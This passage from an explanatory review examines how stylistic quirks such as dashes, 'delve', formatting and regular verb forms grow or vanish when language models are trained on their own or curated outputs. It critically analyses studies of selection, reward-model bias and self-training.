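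Chains can also have many possible end points. Gurkan and colleagues cite an experiment by Hintze and others in which one model drew a picture, another described it, and the description became the next prompt. The 700 chains ended in 12 visual motifs. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) reviews work in which whether a text converges, oscillates or wanders depends on the prompt and the design of the loop. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), which passed texts through repeated translation, adding languages or models often distorted the text more.

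Texts passed between models often move in a consistent direction. They may end up in a cycle or at one of several end points, depending on the model, the task, the instruction and the sampling.

### Why fixed models can't show what training will do

The formula for the end point requires fixed weights, since it uses the same I and s for each block of 50 rewrites. When models are trained in sequence, each round can change I and s, so the end point can move while the text is still approaching it.

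Rewriting chains also use text differently from training. In a chain, each model reads the previous model's text and rewrites it. In training, thousands of texts adjust the weights, and the new model then answers prompts without seeing any of them. Suppose a model uses 8 dashes per 1,000 words when it writes from scratch, but its repeated rewrites of any text converge on 12.5. If it writes its successor's training data from scratch and the successor copies the frequencies exactly, the successor also uses 8. A researcher who relied on the rewriting chain would wrongly expect the frequency to rise.

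The higher figure matters if developers train on text that models have rewritten many times. A successor that learned perfectly from that text would use 12.5 dashes when writing from scratch. But its own rewrites might converge on a different rate, because the training could also change how it rewrites.

A rewriting chain can also fail to show a quirk's growth, because it has no equivalent of the second pass over the same answers in the experiment by Sumit and colleagues, or of the reward that favoured answers with goblins.

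Trained models may still have attractors of their own. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) found that five Llama 2 runs had similar profiles after ten generations, including regular word forms and a narrower range of constructions. The paper interprets this as convergence on the model's prior, as in iterated learning. A measure of the difference between runs fell from 0.042 to 0.019, but both values are small. Because the runs were already similar at the start, they are weaker evidence of an attractor than the sweetener texts, which started far apart.

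A direct test would have a model rewrite texts repeatedly until their dash rate settles, then train two lines of successors from that model, one starting on text with a much higher dash rate and the other on text with a much lower one. If training leads to the same end point as rewriting, both lines should move towards the settled rate.

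## How does choosing among outputs make a quirk grow?

A rewriting chain passes on every output, but developers usually select which outputs to train on. They have a model write several answers to a prompt, keep the ones that a person or a reward model ranks highest, and train the next model on those. Users also select when they repost the one chatbot answer they liked and discard the rest. If answers with a quirk are chosen slightly more often than answers without it, the quirk becomes more common in each generation, even if the next model copies the chosen answers perfectly.

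### A slight preference, repeated

Take again the model that opens 2% of its answers with "Great question". It writes two independent answers to each prompt, someone picks the better one, and the successor learns the exact frequencies among the winners. An answer with the opening beats one without it 55% of the time. If p is the current rate, both answers have the opening with probability p², and the winner then has it too. Only one of them has it with probability 2p(1 − p), and that one wins 55% of the time. The successor's rate is therefore

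p′ = p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.55 = p + 0.1 × p(1 − p).

At a win rate of 50%, the added term disappears and p′ = p, as in perfect copying. At 55%, the opening appears in 2.2% of answers after one round, 5% after 10, 12% after 20, 50% after 40 and 73% after 50. The opening spreads fastest when it appears in about half of answers, because half of all pairs then contain one answer with it and one without. When it is very rare or nearly universal, few pairs differ in this way, so the judge's preference has little effect.

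The preference would not be visible after a single round. If the successor learns from 3,000 winning answers, random drift is usually about a quarter of a percentage point, which is more than the 0.2 points that selection adds. But selection pushes in the same direction every round. After ten rounds it has added three points, while drift typically shifts the result by one or two points in either direction.

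Small differences in the win rate have large effects later on. The table shows how common a quirk becomes if it starts at 2%.

| Win rate against answers without the quirk | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 2% |
| 52.4% | 3% | 18% |
| 55% | 5% | 73% |
| 60% | 11% | over 99% |

Juzek and Ward measured the 52.4% share for abstracts rich in AI-typical words. Their data are also consistent with an even split, and the table shows why it would take a much larger experiment to settle whether such a preference matters.

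Unlike sharpened sampling, selection can also make a rare option more frequent than a common one. The option must appear among the candidates, so a quirk at 0% stays at 0% whichever outputs the judge picks.

### Quirks that accompany something valued

A quirk can grow even if judges don't like it or notice it. Suppose judges choose answers only for playfulness. At first, 10% of answers are playful, and 11% of those mention a goblin, compared with 1% of the other answers, so goblins appear in 2% of answers overall. As playful answers take over, that figure rises to 11% and stops, because the judges don't care which playful answers mention goblins. Biologists call a similar process hitchhiking, in which a gene variant spreads because it sits next to a useful one.

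That ceiling holds only while the judge ignores the quirk. If answers with goblins win more often, a reward model trained on those choices may start to reward the goblins themselves. Playful answers with goblins then beat playful answers without them, and the rate can rise towards 100%. The scores from OpenAI's Nerdy reward are compatible with both a judge that ignores goblins and one that rewards them.

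There is good evidence that reward models make this mistake with other features. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote answers to 100 questions so that the two versions differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair, and the paper compared the majority's choice with those of four reward models and three commercial chatbots acting as judges. Across the five features, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority's in 39.4% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from people's more than half the time.

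The researchers then examined 2,500 pairs from the data used to train these reward models. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, that answer was chosen 54.4% of the time, close to the 55% in the worked example. In the rewritten pairs, however, the five features on average correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) and positively with the reward models' choices (0.36). Plausibly, features such as jargon had accompanied something people valued in the original data, and the reward models learned to reward the features themselves.

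Lists differ from the other features because people mostly agreed with the models' choices. The models chose the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs, and the reward models' choices differed from people's only about 15% of the time. For the other features, developers can correct part of the error. When Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs that marked the exaggerated version as rejected, the overall rate of conflict with human choices fell from 39.4% to 32.5%.

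### The theory of curated self-training

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) generalizes the pairwise formula to a user who sees K outputs and picks one. Each output x has a reward r(x), which measures how much the user likes it, and the user picks x with probability e^(r(x)) divided by the sum of e^(r) over all K outputs. For K = 2, this is the Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies most preference training. A 55% win rate corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.2.

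The next model copies the chosen outputs exactly, so the probability of each output changes to

p′(x) = p(x) × average of [K e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + sum of e^r over the K − 1 competitors)],

where the average runs over competitors drawn at random from the current model. More candidates make selection stronger. With a reward advantage of 0.2, a rare quirk grows by 10% per round when users choose between two outputs and by 16% when they choose among four. As K increases without limit, the growth approaches 22%, and a quirk that starts at 2% reaches 13% after ten rounds instead of 5%.

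In this limit, Ferbach and colleagues show that t rounds of training on the chosen outputs have the same effect as one run of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF normally includes a penalty, of strength β, that keeps the model close to its starting version. Training for t rounds corresponds to β = 1/t, so the penalty weakens with every round. A developer who only fine-tunes on popular outputs is therefore doing preference optimisation without calculating a reward.

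They also prove that if the loop uses no other data, only the outputs with the highest reward remain in the end, in their original proportions to each other. This is why the goblins in the example stop at 11%, their original share among playful answers. The proof assumes that rewards are fixed and have an upper limit, that the first model already produces some of the best outputs, and that each successor copies without error.

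The team tested the theory on toy datasets and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, an image model produced 50,000 pictures, and simulated users selected 2,500 for the next round of training. When the reward was an image classifier's confidence that a picture showed an aeroplane, aeroplanes came to dominate. In another run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its top class, whichever that was. This reward didn't target any particular class, but the classifier's confidence is higher for some classes than others. The mix became more and more uneven, a clear case of hitchhiking, though in pictures rather than prose.

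### How much human text holds a quirk back

Keeping real data in the training set limits a quirk's growth but doesn't cancel the preference for it. Ferbach and colleagues prove that a model repeatedly retrained on a mix of real data and curated outputs still ends up with a higher average reward than the real data, provided that rewards differ at all. They also prove a limit on how far the model's outputs can drift from the real data, but only if curated outputs make up less than 1/K of each training set, where K is the number of outputs users choose among. The curated share must therefore be less than half for two outputs and less than a quarter for four. In a CIFAR-10 run with two thirds real pictures, the classes stayed roughly balanced while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

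In the pairwise example, this protection can fail abruptly as the share of human text falls. Suppose people use "Great question" in 0.1% of their answers, and each training set mixes human text with winners chosen at the same 55% win rate. The model's rate settles at 0.11% if half of the set is human text, 0.9% if a tenth is, and 47% if a twentieth is. The change comes when the human share drops below about 9%, because selection then multiplies a rare quirk faster than human text dilutes it.

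A mild preference could therefore have almost no effect in pretraining data, where people still wrote most of the text, and a large effect in fine-tuning data, where models write nearly all the answers.

### Owners and users as successive filters

A model's developer chooses which outputs to train on, and users choose which of the released model's outputs to share, some of which later become training data. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) analyses a loop in which an owner and a public take turns choosing outputs, each using the Bradley–Terry rule with its own reward.

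If the owner and the public share some favourite outputs, only those survive in the long run. If they share none, the owner's favourites survive, and the public chooses only among those. So a quirk spreads to every answer if both like it, and disappears if the public likes it but the owner doesn't.

The owner's advantage depends on how the researchers set up the loop. In their equations, the next model copies the owner's selection, and the public then chooses from that model's outputs. If each side instead filtered what the other had kept, and chose from many candidates, every round would multiply a quirk's odds by both preferences. A quirk that users favoured exactly as strongly as the owner disfavoured it would then stay equally common, whichever side chose first.

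Falahati and colleagues also prove an impossibility theorem for cases in which the two sides' favourites differ. No loop of this kind can meet all of the following conditions at once:

- Outputs that are favourites of only one side remain in circulation, for both sides.
- Both sides have equal influence on the result.
- The result doesn't depend on the first model.

The theorem assumes Bradley–Terry choices, fixed rewards and perfect copying. The analysis also assumes that the original data shrink to a negligible share of the total, so the theorem applies to models trained almost entirely on earlier models' output. This last assumption is the easiest for developers to avoid. If every training set is 10% human text, each kind of output stays at least a tenth as common as it is in human text, so nothing that people write disappears completely.

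### When models learn from each other

Companies also train on text from other companies' models, which can undo the choices of a model's own raters. Suppose model A trains half on its own winners and half on model B's, while B trains only on its own. When just one of two answers has the quirk, A's raters pick the one without it 55% of the time, and B's raters pick the one with it 55% of the time. B's rate climbs towards 100%, and A's follows. A's raters can only slow the rise, because in more and more of the pairs they compare, both answers have the quirk.

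Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, study a more general version, in which two models train on real data, raw model output and curated output, some of it from each other. If both use enough real data, the pair settles into a single stable state. Adding more curated data brings an isolated model's output closer to what users prefer, but in a linked pair it can push the output further away, because a change in one model's output alters the other model, whose output then becomes training data for the first.

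The proofs assume strongly convex loss functions, which give training a single best solution. Large neural networks don't meet this assumption, but experiments that relaxed it showed the same kind of reversal. A developer who penalises a quirk in its own model's answers may therefore also have to check the text it takes from others.

### What people and reward models choose

These theorems show what follows from a given preference. Most measurements on language models cover only one step of the loop, the choice a person or a reward model makes between two answers. Ren and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that cover the whole loop with text, and answers grew longer over repeated rounds of DPO.

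Measured preferences for style are large enough to matter. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) searched seven collections of preference data for features that distinguish paired answers, then tested which features predicted the chosen answer when length was equal. In votes from Chatbot Arena, Markdown formatting such as headings, lists and bold type was associated with a win rate 19 percentage points higher, roughly as if a formatted answer beat a plain one 60% of the time. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* also found strong preferences for length and formatting when users compared answers live.

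Other preferences depend on who is judging. Reddit users favoured jokes and informal language, while annotators in two of the other collections disfavoured them. Developers often mix such datasets, so one group's taste can cancel another's, and which quirks grow may depend on how much of each dataset is used. Movva and colleagues note that their results are correlations, so formatted answers may have been better in ways the analysis missed. Even then, a reward model trained on the same votes could still learn to reward the formatting.

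Familiar wording may have an advantage of its own. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang, Yu and colleagues call this typicality bias and connect it with psychological findings that people like familiar, easily processed material more and find it more believable. To test it, they took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. Of two such answers, the one that a base model considered more probable tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. The researchers describe this as

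reward = true usefulness + α × log π(y),

where π(y) is the base model's probability for answer y and α is the strength of the bias. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, and both estimates were clearly above zero.

Put into the standard formula for RLHF, this bias has a familiar effect. Among equally useful answers, the trained model's probabilities become proportional to

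π(y)^(1 + α/β),

where β is again the strength of the penalty for leaving the base model. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, which has the same effect as a temperature of 0.5. Raters who favour familiar text can therefore sharpen a model's habits even if everyone samples from it at temperature 1.

The measured values of α can't be used directly in that formula, because the fit used the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. Matching answers for correctness also leaves other differences, such as clarity, that could make an answer both more probable and more helpful. The bias strengthens only what is already likely under the base model. It could explain why a chatbot asked repeatedly for a coffee joke keeps telling the same one, but it doesn't explain goblins well, or "nuanced", which Llama's base version hardly used.

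A further feedback loop would arise if training made each generation of models write more predictably and also reward predictability more when judging answers for the next generation. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) looked for this in two families of open 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. Models from every training stage wrote short stories and judged pairs of stories by the other family.

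Training made the writing more predictable. Measured by a base model from the other family, the trained models' stories were 7% to 9% less surprising per token for OLMo-2 and about 24% to 25% less for Zephyr. But when the trained judges chose the better of two stories, their preference for the more predictable one grew by less than one percentage point. Given the uncertainty in that estimate, the growth could be as large as 2.7 points on an average pair, enough to matter over 50 rounds. Training also made the judges more sensitive to the stories' length and the order they appeared in, so a length habit has a clearer way to reinforce itself. The judges never read stories from their own family, so the experiment doesn't show whether they favour their own quirks.

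### When tastes change

A quirk stops growing if raters tire of it. Suppose answers with the quirk win 55% of comparisons when it is rare, and this win rate falls by 2.5 percentage points for every ten-point rise in the quirk's frequency. Once the quirk appears in 20% of answers, its win rate is 50% and it stops growing. Above 20%, selection brings its frequency back down. This correction is slow to begin because raters comparing two answers can't see the thousands of others with the same quirk, so they have to tire of it from what they read elsewhere.

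Exposure can instead make people want more of what they have seen. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models users whose preferences move a small step towards the model's average output after every round. Without real data, any output with a large enough head start comes to dominate, and the users end up preferring it. In one experiment with CIFAR-10 pictures, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds when simulated users initially liked aeroplanes, and cats came to dominate when the users initially liked cats.

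With 90% real pictures in each training set, the classes stayed close to balanced from both starting points. Wei and colleagues prove that enough real data always leads to a single end point, but the amount their proof requires is extremely conservative. The formula requires about 88% real data even if no output ever beats another more than 55% of the time. For preferences as strong as those in the picture experiment, it would allow only about one curated example in ten billion. The theorem therefore does not cover the 90% result, which is an experimental finding. The team also ran the loop on GPT-2 with news articles, but tracked only four topics, such as sport and business, so the effect on style remains untested.

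There is little evidence on how people's tastes change. LMArena (2025), now called Arena, released 140,000 conversations with users' votes from April to July 2025 and found that the influence of style on votes was "fairly stable". Three months may be too short for people to tire of headings and bold type. Individual words can become unpopular faster. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* reports an experiment in which 201 people in India compared abstracts with and without notorious AI words. Most of the abstracts with such words had "delve" in the first sentence. Juzek and Ward later wrote that people had disfavoured texts containing "delve".

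The models' own use of "delve" has fallen as well. Yakura and colleagues had successive GPT models revise scientific abstracts and compared the results with the human originals. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the odds of "delve" were about 380 times as high as in the originals. The ratio was about 100 for GPT-4 Turbo, 40 for GPT-4o and 0.7 for GPT-5, which used the word less than people did. Something must have pushed GPT-5's use below the human rate, such as raters who disliked the word, a filter on the training data or a penalty in the reward. If judges had only stopped preferring "delve", its use would have stayed the same, and fresh human text could have lowered it only to the human rate. OpenAI has not said what caused the drop.

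## Which features of language grow and which disappear under self-training?

When a model trains on its own text, its style changes even if nobody chooses among the outputs. Early experiments mostly tracked diversity scores, but two studies from 2026 counted particular features in each generation. They disagree about which features disappear. Liu argues that grammatically complex constructions disappear while simple ones spread. Guo, Wu and Yiu, in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, find that rare constructions go first. The passive, which is complex but fairly common, should therefore disappear on Liu's account but outlast rarer constructions on the other.

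### Early signs of narrowing

Machine translation was losing rare forms before ChatGPT existed. In *Losing our Tail, Again*, Vanmassenhove (2025) describes earlier experiments in which translation systems disproportionately translated the English "president" as the masculine *président* instead of the feminine *présidente*. After repeated training, the feminine plural *présidentes* disappeared.

Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, ran a similar test on OPT-350M, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on news summaries, scientific abstracts or stories written by people, then had it generate an equally large set of texts to train the next model. Each of the next five models started from the original weights and was fine-tuned on the previous model's texts. One of their measures was the number of different three-word sequences divided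 by the total number. For stories, this was 70.6% in human text, 44.2% for the first model and 38.6% for the sixth. For abstracts, the figures were 75.0%, 48.3% and 29.5%, and for news summaries 81.1%, 68.5% and 49.2%.

The researchers conclude that diversity declines fastest in creative writing, but their figures only partly support this. Most of the loss in stories was already present in the first model, which had trained only on human text. From the first model to the sixth, the share of distinct sequences fell by 13% for stories, 28% for summaries and 39% for abstracts. Variety in sentence structure did fall most for stories, by 54%, compared with 50% for summaries. The researchers also sampled summaries and abstracts at a lower temperature than stories, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the task from that of the temperature.

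Papers in computational linguistics often include links to code or data, and this habit grew across generations in the continuations of one abstract. The first model's continuation had no links, the third generation's had three, and the fifth generation's had five, most of them introduced by nearly identical sentences.

### Seventeen features in five models

Liu's study directly counts habits in the writing of five small open models, from GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to Pythia-2.8B (2.8 billion). In each round of continued training, a model wrote 3,000 texts of 256 tokens, each continuing one of 32 sentence openings, and then trained on them once. After ten rounds, the features in GPT-2's writing had changed as follows.

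| Structural depth | Change in rate per token |
|---|---|
| 0 | Discourse markers such as "however" +126%, hedges +44%, em dashes +29%, exclamation marks −99% |
| 1 | Regular past tense +80%, "And", "But" or "So" at the start of a sentence +19%, coordination within sentences −14%, quotation marks −15%, semicolons −64%, colons −65% |
| 2 | Adverbial clauses +2%, relative clauses −28%, irregular past tense −52%, passives −56%, parentheses −57%, question marks −92% |
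| 3 | Subjunctives −53% |

Under Liu's structural depth hypothesis, the deeper a feature is, the faster it disappears, and its starting frequency matters much less. Structural depth is the number of nested grammatical relations a feature needs. An em dash can stand between almost any two phrases, so Liu gives it a depth of 0. A relative clause, as in "the book that she lent me", puts one clause inside another and has a depth of 2.

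To test this, Liu ranked the features by depth and by speed of loss, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. Pooled over all 17 features in all five models, the correlation was 0.54, with a 95% interval of 0.43 to 0.63. In individual models, it ranged from 0.37 in GPT-2 to 0.71 in Pythia-2.8B. The 85 data points are not independent, since they are the same 17 features measured in five models, three of which share their training data. But averaging each feature over the five models still gives a correlation of 0.66, so the pattern does not come from counting features repeatedly. The pattern is less stable in a single model. In three repeats of the GPT-2 run with different random seeds, the correlation averaged only 0.14 after six generations.

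Some of the depth scores are debatable. "Walked" and "went" do the same grammatical job, yet Liu gives regular past forms a 1 and irregular ones a 2, because irregular verbs appeared more often in embedded positions in an annotated sample. Scoring both as 1 does not change the overall result. A question mark also gets a 2, although "Why?" contains no nesting. The counts are also rough. The program that detects passives recognises only regular verb forms and finds about 31% of the passives that human annotators find.

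The larger models changed differently from GPT-2. In Pythia-2.8B, features of depth 0 more than quadrupled on average, those of depth 1 rose by 51%, and the deeper ones hardly changed (−3% and +4%). In Pythia-1.4B, passives halved, but question marks rose by 44% and parentheses by 723%, which Liu attributes to a shift toward forum-style text full of brackets. The growth of connectives and hedges is therefore more consistent than the collapse of complex grammar, which is clearest in the smallest model.

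In GPT-2, most of the change came early. Discourse markers had more than doubled by the fourth generation and then levelled off. Passives fell to a third of their original rate by the fourth generation and then recovered to 45%. These curves look more like a shift to a new level than a continuing trend. Liu argues that losses compound because each generation trains on text that underrepresents the feature even more, but compounding alone would have kept passives falling.

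### The control with human text

Repeated fine-tuning could change a model's style regardless of the text it is trained on. To test this, Liu repeated the same rounds of fine-tuning on GPT-2, using 3,000 new human-written web texts in each round. The correlation between depth and speed of loss was 0.04, so further training alone does not produce the pattern.

The control is less reassuring about individual features. Liu describes their rates of change as near zero, but the largest was 0.046 per generation on a logarithmic scale, which adds up to a change of more than a third over ten generations. The 29% growth in em dashes under self-training is only about 0.025 per generation on the same scale. Without the control's figure for em dashes, it is hard to say how much of their growth self-training caused.

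### Why did exclamation marks vanish?

Exclamation marks are the main exception to the hypothesis. They have a depth of 0 and should have grown, but fell by 99%, more than any other feature. Leaving them out raises GPT-2's correlation from 0.37 to 0.60.

Liu's full formula has a second term, sampling dependence, which measures how much a feature relies on random sampling rather than appearing even when the model always picks the most probable word. Features that rely on sampling are supposed to grow. GPT-2 produced no em dashes or exclamation marks when it always picked the most probable word, so the formula gives both the same forecast.

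Liu adds a threshold to explain why only one of them grew. Exclamation marks started at 1.03 per 1,000 tokens, supposedly too few to start a self-reinforcing loop. But hedges started at 1.16 and grew by 44%, so the threshold would have to fall in the narrow gap between these two rates. Among the three features that grew, a higher starting rate did not bring more growth, since em dashes were the most common, at 2.42, and grew the least.

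The rate of 1.03 was not tiny in practice either. If the rate was similar in the training texts, each round contained about 790 exclamation marks. Drift would typically change that count by around 4%, but the frequency of exclamation marks fell by 83% in two generations. The threshold looks like it was added to fit one awkward case, although Liu presents the disappearance of exclamation marks as a confirmed prediction.

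### The role of the sampling settings

Liu's models generated their training texts at a temperature of 0.9 and chose only among the 50 most probable tokens, with a nucleus cut-off of 0.95. They also used a repetition penalty, which makes a token less likely to appear again in the same text. These settings may explain much of the growth in connectives and hedges.

In a shorter test of five generations, Liu had GPT-2 sample at temperature 1 without any cut-off. Depth-2 features fell by 27% on average, while depth-0 and depth-1 features each fell by about 11%. Complex features still declined more, but simple ones no longer grew as a group. The depth-0 average includes exclamation marks, but even if these had disappeared entirely, the other three features would have grown by only about 19% on average, compared with 68% by the fourth generation of the main run. Such weak growth is hard to reconcile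 with the theory that random sampling drives it, because this was the most random setting Liu tried.

The repetition penalty might have this effect. A model that avoids repeating itself can still move from "however" to "moreover" to "therefore", but passives keep needing forms of "be", and relative clauses "that", "which" or "who". Liu did not run two versions that differed only in the penalty, so this is a guess.

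### Richer on average, poorer in particular

While passives and questions declined, GPT-2's writing scored higher on the usual measures of complexity. Grammatical trees became 45% deeper and words 25% longer. The number of different words per hundred rose from 89 to 98. Liu calls this combination the superficial complexity paradox.

Average tree depth can rise just because simple sentences have disappeared. Suppose 10 of every 100 sentences are questions with an average depth of 3, and the other 90 are statements with an average depth of 4. The average for all 100 is 3.9. If the model stops producing questions and its statements stay the same, the average rises to 4. Longer chains of clauses joined by connectives would raise it further.

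The repetition penalty probably explains much of the vocabulary figure. When 98 of a hundred words are different, even "the" is rarely repeated. Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, had a small Llama model respond to 2,000 prompts under 37 different settings. One of their scores is the average number of words a text runs before fewer than 72% of them are different. Human texts scored 95 and the model's unadjusted output scored 121. A repetition penalty of 1.05 raised the score to 428, and a penalty of 1.10, the strength Liu used, raised it to about 1,600. Liu's models trained on text generated with this penalty, then generated new text with the same penalty, and repeated this cycle ten times.

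Liu attributes the deeper trees to the model stringing clauses together instead of nesting them. The sample sentence from the tenth generation doesn't illustrate this well. Liu finds no embedded question in it and no subordination beyond one "while" clause, but it contains the embedded question "how quickly humans can adapt" and a clause that depends on "some argue". A separate measure of clause embedding rose by 33%. Some kinds of nesting therefore seem to have grown while others declined.

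### Prompts and genre

All 32 of Liu's sentence openings are statements. The sample from the tenth generation reads like an essay on climate change, while a sample from the start reads like a news report with a quotation. If the model gradually wrote more essays and fewer news stories, dialogues and forum posts, many of the counts would change even if its style within each genre stayed the same.

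Suppose dialogue has 10 question marks and 2 hedges per 1,000 words, essays have 1 question mark and 6 hedges, and a model's output starts as half dialogue and half essays. If dialogue shrinks to 5% of the output, question marks fall by 74% and hedges rise by 45%. A similar decline in news reports could explain the loss of irregular past forms, because news reports often use "said" and "told".

Liu acknowledges this risk and offers three arguments against it. The correlation rises to 0.57 without question marks and exclamation marks, the two features most sensitive to genre. It also holds for models whose original training data contained fewer essays. And some pairs of features with similar uses changed in opposite directions, such as em dashes and parentheses in GPT-2.

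None of these arguments is conclusive. Removing two features leaves others that vary by genre, including hedges and quotation marks. All five models continued the same 32 openings, regardless of their earlier training text. Liu chose the pairs for their contrast, and in Pythia-1.4B parentheses became far more common instead of rarer.

The human-text control doesn't help here because it used varied web pages, while the self-trained models saw only continuations of the 32 openings. *Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering* (2026) has a more suitable control, in which the comparison models train repeatedly on the original human-written answers and so stay within one subject and one format. The equivalent for Liu would be human essays that begin with similar statements. Sorting the generated texts by genre and counting features within each group would also help.

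### Rare constructions and regular verbs

Guo, Wu and Yiu worked on a larger scale and used restarted training. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, each with 7 billion parameters, for ten generations. Each generation produced 50,000 passages at a temperature of 0.8, and the next trained on them for three epochs. They ran each condition with five random seeds.

The team divided 50 English grammatical constructions into four groups by frequency and measured how much of its original variety each group kept. After ten generations of Llama 2, the rarest group had kept 32% and the most common group 88%. The program that identifies constructions makes more mistakes on rare ones, but correcting for this would raise the rarest group's figure only to about 39%.

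Quotative inversion ("said Mary") was the first construction to fall below half of its original level, after the second generation. Rhetorical questions and pairs such as "the more, the merrier" followed after the third, and clefts ("it was Mary who called") after the fourth. Simple transitive sentences lasted all ten generations and passives lasted nine. More frequent constructions tended to survive longer (the correlation between log frequency and survival time was 0.73).

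Guo, Wu and Yiu also stress that the constructions lost early are those whose use depends on context, such as a cleft that corrects what someone has just said. But these constructions are rare, and the study doesn't compare contextual and purely grammatical constructions of equal frequency, so frequency alone might explain the order in which constructions disappear.

Verbs became more regular. In a fixed set of 200 English verbs, the share of regular forms rose from 62% to 87%. In German it rose from 48% to 70%, and a similar measure for Turkish rose from 71% to 91%. Rare verbs changed first. "Wringed" had replaced "wrung" by the third generation, but "went" lasted until the tenth, when the model wrote sentences such as "He goed to the store".

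A model that writes "goed" must be applying the general rule for past tenses, because random drift can eliminate a word or make it more common but can't produce one that the training text lacks. This is some of the clearest evidence of a learner's bias in a trained language model. Temperature also affects the share of regular forms, which reached 92% at a temperature of 0.5 but still rose to 81% at a temperature of 1.

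Liu's GPT-2 also used more regular and fewer irregular past forms, but it may not have been making errors like "goed". Liu's program counts words ending in "-ed", so a model that writes "increased" where it used to write "rose" would produce the same result. In Pythia-1.4B, irregular past forms became more common.

Morgan and Levy, in *Frequency-(in)dependent regularization in language production and cultural transmission*, found that the more often two words occur together in a pair such as "bread and butter", the more strongly people prefer one order, so the most frequent pairs are the most regular. This weakens Guo, Wu and Yiu's claim that their models' tendency to regularise closely matches human data, because the models regularise rare verbs first.

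For the word pairs, "regular" means using one expression consistently, while for the verbs it means following a rule that covers other verbs too. In Morgan and Levy's simulation, the effect of a constant preference for consistency builds up over generations in frequent pairs, because many examples pass from one generation to the next. For rare pairs, learners see few examples and rely on what they would expect from the words themselves. The verbs better fit the model by Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths, in which irregular forms survive mainly in frequent meanings.

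### A rise before the fall

Compositionality rose at first and then fell. The team measures it as the extent to which sentences with similar meanings also have similar structures. "Anna sent a parcel to Tom" and "The chef handed a plate to the waiter" have the same roles and the same grammatical template, so pairs like this raise the score. In Llama 2, the score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation, which would have looked like an improvement if the experiment had stopped there, but it fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Accuracy on a separate test of new sentence structures rose from 34% to 39%, then fell to 21%.

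Guo, Wu and Yiu interpret the rise with a theory from iterated learning research. According to the theory, pressure to be easy to learn makes a language more systematic at first, but the language then decays if nobody has to communicate with it. A simpler explanation for the rise is that early rounds remove irregular sentences from messy web text. To test this, the team repeated the experiment with artificial passages that were completely regular from the start. The score still rose, but only from 0.52 to 0.54, a third of the original increase, and then fell to 0.33. Removing irregularities could therefore explain most of the first rise, but not the fall.

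### What filtering preserved

The team also compared passing on all the passages, a random 70%, and the 70% that a larger Llama model rated best. The model rated each passage on whether a reader could answer questions from it, whether its statements were consistent with each other, and whether a summary kept its meaning.

| Llama 2 after ten generations | All passages | Random 70% | Best 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
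| Compositionality (0.41 at the start) | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy on new sentence structures (34% at the start) | 21% | 23% | 41% |
| Regular verb forms (62% at the start) | 87% | 86% | 71% |
| Variety of constructions, in bits | 3.14 | 3.21 | 4.28 |

Random filtering made no clear difference, as expected when 35,000 passages remain. Quality filtering slowed the loss of constructions and irregular verbs and kept compositionality above its starting level. A judge from a different model family, Flan-T5-XL, gave almost the same result for compositionality.

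The researchers credit the pressure to communicate. But both judges had been trained on human text and may simply have marked down passages with forms like "goed". Either way, the filter brings in information that the self-trained model was losing.

Another filter had the opposite effect. When Guo, Shang and colleagues removed the 20% of generated stories that a classifier rated least acceptable as English, diversity fell faster. They suggest that such filters favour common, less inventive sentences. The two experiments also differ in other ways, including model size, but they at least show that "quality filtering" has no fixed effect on style. Filtering for whether a passage makes sense can keep unusual wording that filtering for whether it sounds normal may remove.

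### Does a falling Zipf exponent mean fewer rare words?

In most texts, a few words are extremely common and a great many are rare. Zipf's law describes this by ranking words from most to least frequent and making a word's frequency proportional to

1 / rank^α.

A larger exponent α means that frequency drops more steeply from common words to rare ones. In Llama 2's output, α fell from 1.07 to 0.82 over ten generations, and Guo, Wu and Yiu take this as a sign that rare words were disappearing.

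A lower exponent on its own, however, means that the most common words dominate less. At 1.07, the top word is about 1,600 times as common as the thousandth, while at 0.82 it is only about 290 times as common. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) notes that lowering the temperature makes a model avoid rare words. Dubois and colleagues found that this raises the exponent, from 1.12 at a temperature of 1 to 1.40 at 0.5, compared with 1.20 for human texts. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) also reports steeper curves for model-written text than for human text, though the difference was small for single words.

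Children's speech also shows that a falling Zipf exponent need not mean that speakers are losing words. *The Evolution of the Exponent of Zipf's Law in Language Ontogeny* (Baixeries, Elvevåg and Ferrer-i-Cancho, 2013) analysed recordings of children learning Dutch, English, German and Swedish. The exponent tended to fall as the children grew older and spoke in longer utterances. Because the exponent can also depend on sample length, the researchers compared samples of equal length.

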